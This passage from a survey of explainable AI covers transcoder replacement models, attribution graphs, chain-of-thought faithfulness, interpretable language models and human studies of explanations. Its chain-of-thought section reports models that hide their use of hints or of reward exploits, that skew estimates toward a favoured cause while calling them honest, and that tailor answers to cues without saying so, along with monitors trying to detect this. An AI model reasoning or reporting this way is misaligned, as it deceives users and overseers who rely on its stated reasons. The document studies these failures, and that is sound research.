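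A language model can also write an account of its own reasons, so single-decision explanation has scaled best of the four categories, at least in the size of model it can be applied to. Researchers have tested such accounts on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas Steerling-8B, which is unusually large for a language model built to be readable, has 8 billion. However, these accounts are not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its decision, and all four categories still have old weaknesses when applied to language models.

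### Replacement models

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which are small networks that process each token separately. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer updates by adding its output. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

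Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, swapped the MLP layers for a "cross-layer transcoder". It has millions of units, only a few of which are active on any one token. (Researchers usually call these units features, although they are not inputs to the model.) The units at layer ℓ read the residual stream x, and their activity a helps to predict the MLP outputs y of that layer and all later ones:

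a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ)·x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Training minimises the squared gap between ŷ and y plus a penalty for active units. A readable copy of the bank's model has the same trade-off between accuracy and size, but here the copy has to imitate every MLP layer, not only the final output.

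The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million units, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million units with an average of 235 active, and its reconstruction error was almost twice as high (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, 50% is poor fidelity compared with the 86% to 96% of TREPAN's small trees. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50% for this method.

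*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a far better match of 98.7%, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on small sets of prompts from one kind of task. Long texts could still diverge. If each token had an independent 98.7% chance of matching, the original and the copy would write the same 100 tokens only 27% of the time.

### Error terms and graphs for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They record the original's attention patterns and rescaling factors, hold them fixed, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer.

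Such a match can explain very little, as the bank's linear copy shows. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and short tenure, the copy gives 0.575 and the bank gives 0.7. Adding 0.125 makes the copy exact for this applicant but doesn't explain where the difference comes from. For an applicant with steady income alone, the copy gives 0.325 and the bank gives 0.2, so the correction has to be −0.125.

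From the corrected copy, software draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The link from s to t has the strength

link(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the links into a unit add up to exactly what the unit receives.

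The graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 had one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. The researchers checked this on the original model. Reversing the units for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the old tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the units for the 9 gave 91, when the same pattern would give 92.

Error terms have no incoming links, so influence cannot be traced back past them. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. Another prompt contained a request for malware, disguised with jumbled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

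A graph explains only one prompt because its attention patterns, error terms and active units all come from that prompt. Researchers can also calculate weights between units that hold for every prompt, but these are hard to interpret. Millions of units share the residual stream, and two units that are never active together can still have a strong weight between them. Restricting the analysis to two-digit addition produced a readable map. Ordinary language was harder to map. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no unit was active on all twelve.

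The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. After a story that mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why attention went to that word. Even after software removes the weaker nodes, a graph is large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

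### Copies that work differently from the original

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation, just as two loan rules can give the same decisions for different reasons. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing units and comparing the effects in the corrected copy with those in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

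Newer evidence is more worrying. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, roughly half of all unit activity came from transcoder units that nearly copy a single neuron of the original MLP.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Of a million units, about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, and around half of those were copies of neurons. An explanation that relies on a unit that didn't reappear may describe an accident of training. The transcoders did have units for specific word pairs that no single neuron picked out, but it is unclear whether the original model uses them. A simpler copy of the model, which kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction,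 matched the original's output probabilities more closely than the transcoders did.

The choice of transcoder can also change a study's conclusion. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to steer models writing poetry toward a target by changing transcoder units, and measured how many times more likely the target became. The best result for each transcoder varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the differences varied with the transcoder rather than the model. In one case, the target became 33,860 times more likely, but its probability still reached only 0.9%.

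Another method decomposes a model's weights instead of its activity. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), this approach gives a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than standard transcoders, though part of the advantage may come from a different training objective.

### Reasons that models write for themselves

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before they answer. Anyone who can see this text can read it without special tools. But as with the TED framework, in which a model learns to output a rationale with each decision, the text may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

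To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced its answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Researchers then report the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions it.

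Anthropic's 2025 study gave models six kinds of hint and measured how often their chains of thought acknowledged using them. The rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

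Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

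These percentages depend on who judges the responses. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing one study's 25% with another's 40% is therefore risky, but a 50-point gap between two models in the same study is too large to be explained by differences in judging.

Recent models often ignore planted hints, which makes the test less informative. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used a different kind of pressure. They asked for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the condition. They calculated

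bias = 2·(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that 90% of their estimates fell on that side. For GPT-5.6 the bias was 0.16, or 58% of estimates.

In one example, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million. In the reasoning summary for Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and ended at 36 million, and was repeatedly described as honest. Reasoning from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often contained open statements that the estimate should help the good cause. The comparison is not a fair ranking, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models.

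The bias appears only across many answers. No single estimate of 36 million is provably dishonest.

Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails and files, so a cue may come from somewhere other than the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 public models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model can infer the user's politics from a summary or from raw material such as emails. The researchers multiply two quantities:

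unstated influence = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those come with an open statement of the decision to tailor the answer, the unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. On all 15 models, this figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue arrived through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models to credit their sources narrowed the gap on seven and widened it on four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models' reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message.

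Gema and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers. It reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.019, so the stated reasoning adds little when the influence is this subtle. It may be more useful for detecting other kinds of misbehaviour, and Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that imperfect reasoning text can still be highly informative to a monitor.

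A chain of thought that mentions the cue may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

### Language models built to be readable

Concept bottlenecks, which force an image network to compute named concepts before its answer, have spread to text only recently. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sun and colleagues as an early case of building concepts into a language model's core. The next word can depend on almost anything, so a fixed list of concepts leaves out even more than it does in classifying birds. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a bottleneck often lowers accuracy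 because it discards information that the list doesn't cover. Some designs therefore add a channel that carries this information without tying it to named concepts.

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, does this at a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a final step in which each candidate token's score is an exact sum:

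score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Steerling-8B works like the additive models that hospitals can inspect term by term, but it has over 33,000 named concepts. Nobody could label enough text by hand, so the team trained a separate model to annotate more than a trillion tokens. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what Steerling-8B writes.

The concept-based model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized public models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison combines the effect of making the model readable with the effect of training it with less computing power. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. This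 is probably the best evidence so far that readable language models needn't fall further behind as they grow.

The sum makes only the last step readable. The concept module holds only 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer computes its inputs. Steerling-8B therefore still has the opaque first step of concept networks for images, and a concept's value may still carry information unrelated to its name. Steerling-8B is also 200 times smaller than the largest model that Gema and colleagues tested.

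Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the inside of the network simpler instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

To find out how a model did a simple task, the researchers searched for its circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activity. On average across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention layer copied the type to the end of the string. Removing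 the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

Another circuit detected whether a list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. This suggested that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. When the researchers lengthened the lists, the model began closing nested lists wrongly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than matching known outputs.

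Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They have begun training sparse models to mirror ordinary ones. Changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model carried over to the ordinary model it mirrored, but they call these results preliminary.

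A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

### Highlighting words in a prompt

For text, a highlight map marks the prompt tokens that influenced an output token. Gradients and masking apply directly, and relevance propagation works once it has rules for attention layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a method related to relevance propagation to build attribution graphs, which trace influence between neurons inside a model.

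Long answers make a new error possible when reading these maps. Suppose the bank's language model writes "risky" in its reasoning and then "refuse". A map for "refuse" gives 0.8 to "risky" and 0.2 to the prompt's words about tenure. A map for "risky" gives 0.9 to the words about debt and 0.1 to those about tenure. Someone who looks only at the prompt's words in the map for "refuse" would miss the influence of debt through "risky" and conclude that tenure was the whole reason.

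*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) corrects this by passing influence along through the generated tokens:

total share = direct share + Σ (share of an earlier generated token) × (the prompt's total share in that token)

Debt then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and tenure gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The calculation is only as accurate as the individual maps, so a mistake in the map for "risky" affects every later word that depends on it.

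*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each prompt token affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the chosen one. In tests that removed tokens from the input of six language models, its methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. Removal tests have the same weakness for text as for pictures, because a sentence with missing words is an unusual input.

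*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to link a single word of an answer, such as a name or a year, to the passage that supports it. Its reported accuracy is 11% to 23% better than that of earlier methods. The link helps readers check facts, but it is weaker evidence of how the model produced the word, because the model may have produced it from its training without using the passage.

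Long contexts make all of this harder. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a gradient method needs about 1,000 backward passes and produces 100 million scores linking the two. Hiding the prompt tokens one at a time takes 100,000 runs of the model. Hiding whole paragraphs takes far fewer runs, but it scores paragraphs rather than individual tokens.

Repetition in the input may be a worse problem for masking methods than the computation they require. If a bank's file states an applicant's debt in the application form, the credit report and an officer's note, removing any one of them may leave the model's letter unchanged, and a masking method would then score all three near zero. The same happens with a photograph of two cats, but repetition is far more common in long files than in photographs. Removing all three passages together would reveal the effect of the debt, but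 someone would have to know beforehand which passages to group.

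## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Hiding passages of a bank's file can show what a language model relied on, but not whether a loan officer who sees the result makes better decisions. Testing that requires giving people a task and comparing those who see an explanation with those who see only the model's output. The findings depend on whether people are trying to predict what a model will do, decide whether to take its advice, or find out what is wrong with it.

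### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested linear models, about the simplest kind of readable-by-design model. In four experiments, 3,800 people on an online job marketplace estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction. Some people also saw the model's weights, while for others the model was a black box. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

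In the first experiment, with about 250 people per version, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were much better at guessing what it would predict. The reported test statistic implies an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations over people shown the other versions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since people's adjustments made their estimates worse on average.

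The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it reappeared in two of the later experiments at 0.3 to 0.4.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The difference was no longer significant in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, or in another where a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights of the eight-feature model also made the worst guesses about the model's predictions and the worst price estimates, so eight weights may already have been too many for them.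 This supports Lipton's objection that a linear model can be too large to read.

The study tested one type of model on one task, with lay participants. A bank that gives its officers a point score could still try both remedies with little effort, by asking for the officer's own view first and flagging unusual applications.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

Over-reliance means accepting advice one should have rejected. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies were badly suited to detecting it, because the AI was usually far better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that makes people defer to such an AI improves their results, and using the AI alone improves the results further.

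Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw a single-decision explanation, either words that LIME highlighted or reasons that a person selected or wrote.

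On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. No explanation, even one prepared by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show these opposite effects. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and accepts 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The officer makes 82 correct decisions. If explanations lead the officer to accept 74 right ones and 12 wrong ones, the total is still 82, but the officer catches 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes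 instead of 10.

The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

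Crowd workers judging beer reviews may not be much like professionals. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recruited 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, for 3,735 case reviews across five data sets. The analysts saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. None of the eight improved the analysts' accuracy, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness scores, poorly predicted how clear the analysts found an explanation. Professional experience therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make these explanations useful.

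### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

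Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention. That advice may be too broad, because the analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and some kinds of explanation could work even if the average across all kinds shows no significant effect.

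The results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another with the same design, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

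The same team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). But this time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

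This result is suggestive but does not overturn the earlier finding. The team calls the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors it examined. The result is also consistent with over-reliance. Gains over people alone were largest when the AI was stronger than the people, and people then do better by accepting more advice, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad.

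### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, so its explanations could make over-reliance worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

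| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Half the answers were wrong, so the acceptance rate for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

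The figures support this only in part. People who saw the full chain of thought made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides, because they accepted more of the right answers. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The lower acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw two-sided arguments is therefore promising but unproven. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues had also found less over-reliance when they highlighted evidence for both answers.

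Other experiments show that people are bad at using a model's reasoning to check its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used chains of thought that contained errors. Participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those who trusted the model more noticed fewer errors.

Sources seem to help users more than explanations do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources they could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim, which could mislead readers who don't open the links.

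*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises work that may reconcile the findings. According to that work, explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Highlighting a word in a beer review saves little effort because the reader still has to read the review, but a link to the line of a credit report that states an applicant's debt could save a loan officer a lot of effort.

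Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These measures, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance in experiments, but they often made systems harder to use and users less satisfied.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Developers often use explanations to look for false cues, such as the photographer's tag that identified the horse pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers planted such cues by training image networks on pictures in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

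They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad highlight maps, concept scores based on concept activation vectors, or a ranking of the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

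| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group with concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and it did so only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not already know about the cue.

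That seems slightly too harsh on highlight maps and concept scores. Even without a warning, people who saw either one rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 might lead a careful developer to investigate further, though it would not stop a careless one from using the model. People who saw the training pictures gave every model the same rating, so the pictures did not help.

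Measurements of the maps help explain the result. For networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted tag, with a score of 1 meaning identical. On X-rays that contained the tag, the maps of faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of sound networks, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same X-rays, so a developer could easily suspect a sound network. For the blurred background, the maps of faulty networks scored at most 0.21.

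Maps of X-rays without the tag gave little sign that anything was wrong. To notice the problem, a developer therefore has to look at the map of a picture that contains the cue. This was likely with the horses because the tag was common. If a cue appears in one picture in a thousand, a developer who looks at 50 maps has about a 5% chance of seeing it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown false cues. It measures how much explanations of sound and faulty models differ, but it doesn't test the explanations on people. Automated checks can use this difference, but a person looking at one model's maps has no maps from a sound copy to compare them with.

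### What developers, auditors and applicants need

One reply to these disappointing results is that the experiments tested explanations on the wrong people. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four groups: developers who debug a model, operators such as doctors and bankers who act on its outputs, validators such as auditors, and the people whom its decisions affect. Their design framework recommends gradient methods and approximations such as LIME for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for everyone except developers. They did not test whether each group does better with its recommended methods.

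Some evidence supports this distinction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the unusual apartments for their experiment by reading the model's weights, which showed that it overvalued extra bathrooms. Those weights seem to have distracted people estimating a price, but they helped the researchers predict where the model would fail.

Technical or professional background alone doesn't explain the difference, though. The fraud analysts were experienced and gained nothing in accuracy, and many of the people who failed to reject a faulty dog classifier had trained models themselves. The chance to follow up a suspicion may matter more. A developer can query the model many times with altered inputs, while a fraud analyst with a queue of cases sees one explanation and has to decide. This would also fit the bail experiment, in which exploring the explanations interactively seemed to protect students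 from misleading approximations.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported testing their method on people.

The true share is probably higher, because a paper can describe a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which evaluated a method with users. They also note that even if their own count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. The evidence may also be weaker than the number of studies implies. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts,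 and many simply asked participants whether they found a method explainable.

Of the four categories, single-decision explanations have the most evidence from tests with people, mainly on attributions and highlighted words. There is some evidence on highlight maps for images, including the dog-breed experiment. For readable-by-design models, the apartment experiments tested only linear models, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that trees or rule lists could give different results. Suh and colleagues found researchers who skipped human tests on the grounds that their method was explainable by design. Concept networks are attractive because they can be corrected, but in the main experiments the corrections came from stored labels rather than from radiologists or birdwatchers at work.

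Whole-model approximations seem to have the least evidence that they help users. The bail experiment measured whether law students trusted a model, not whether they made better decisions with it.

Popoola and Sheppard point out that no existing measure of explanation fairness captures whether all groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it. None of the experiments above followed loan applicants after a refusal to see whether those who received an explanation were more likely to get the loan next time.
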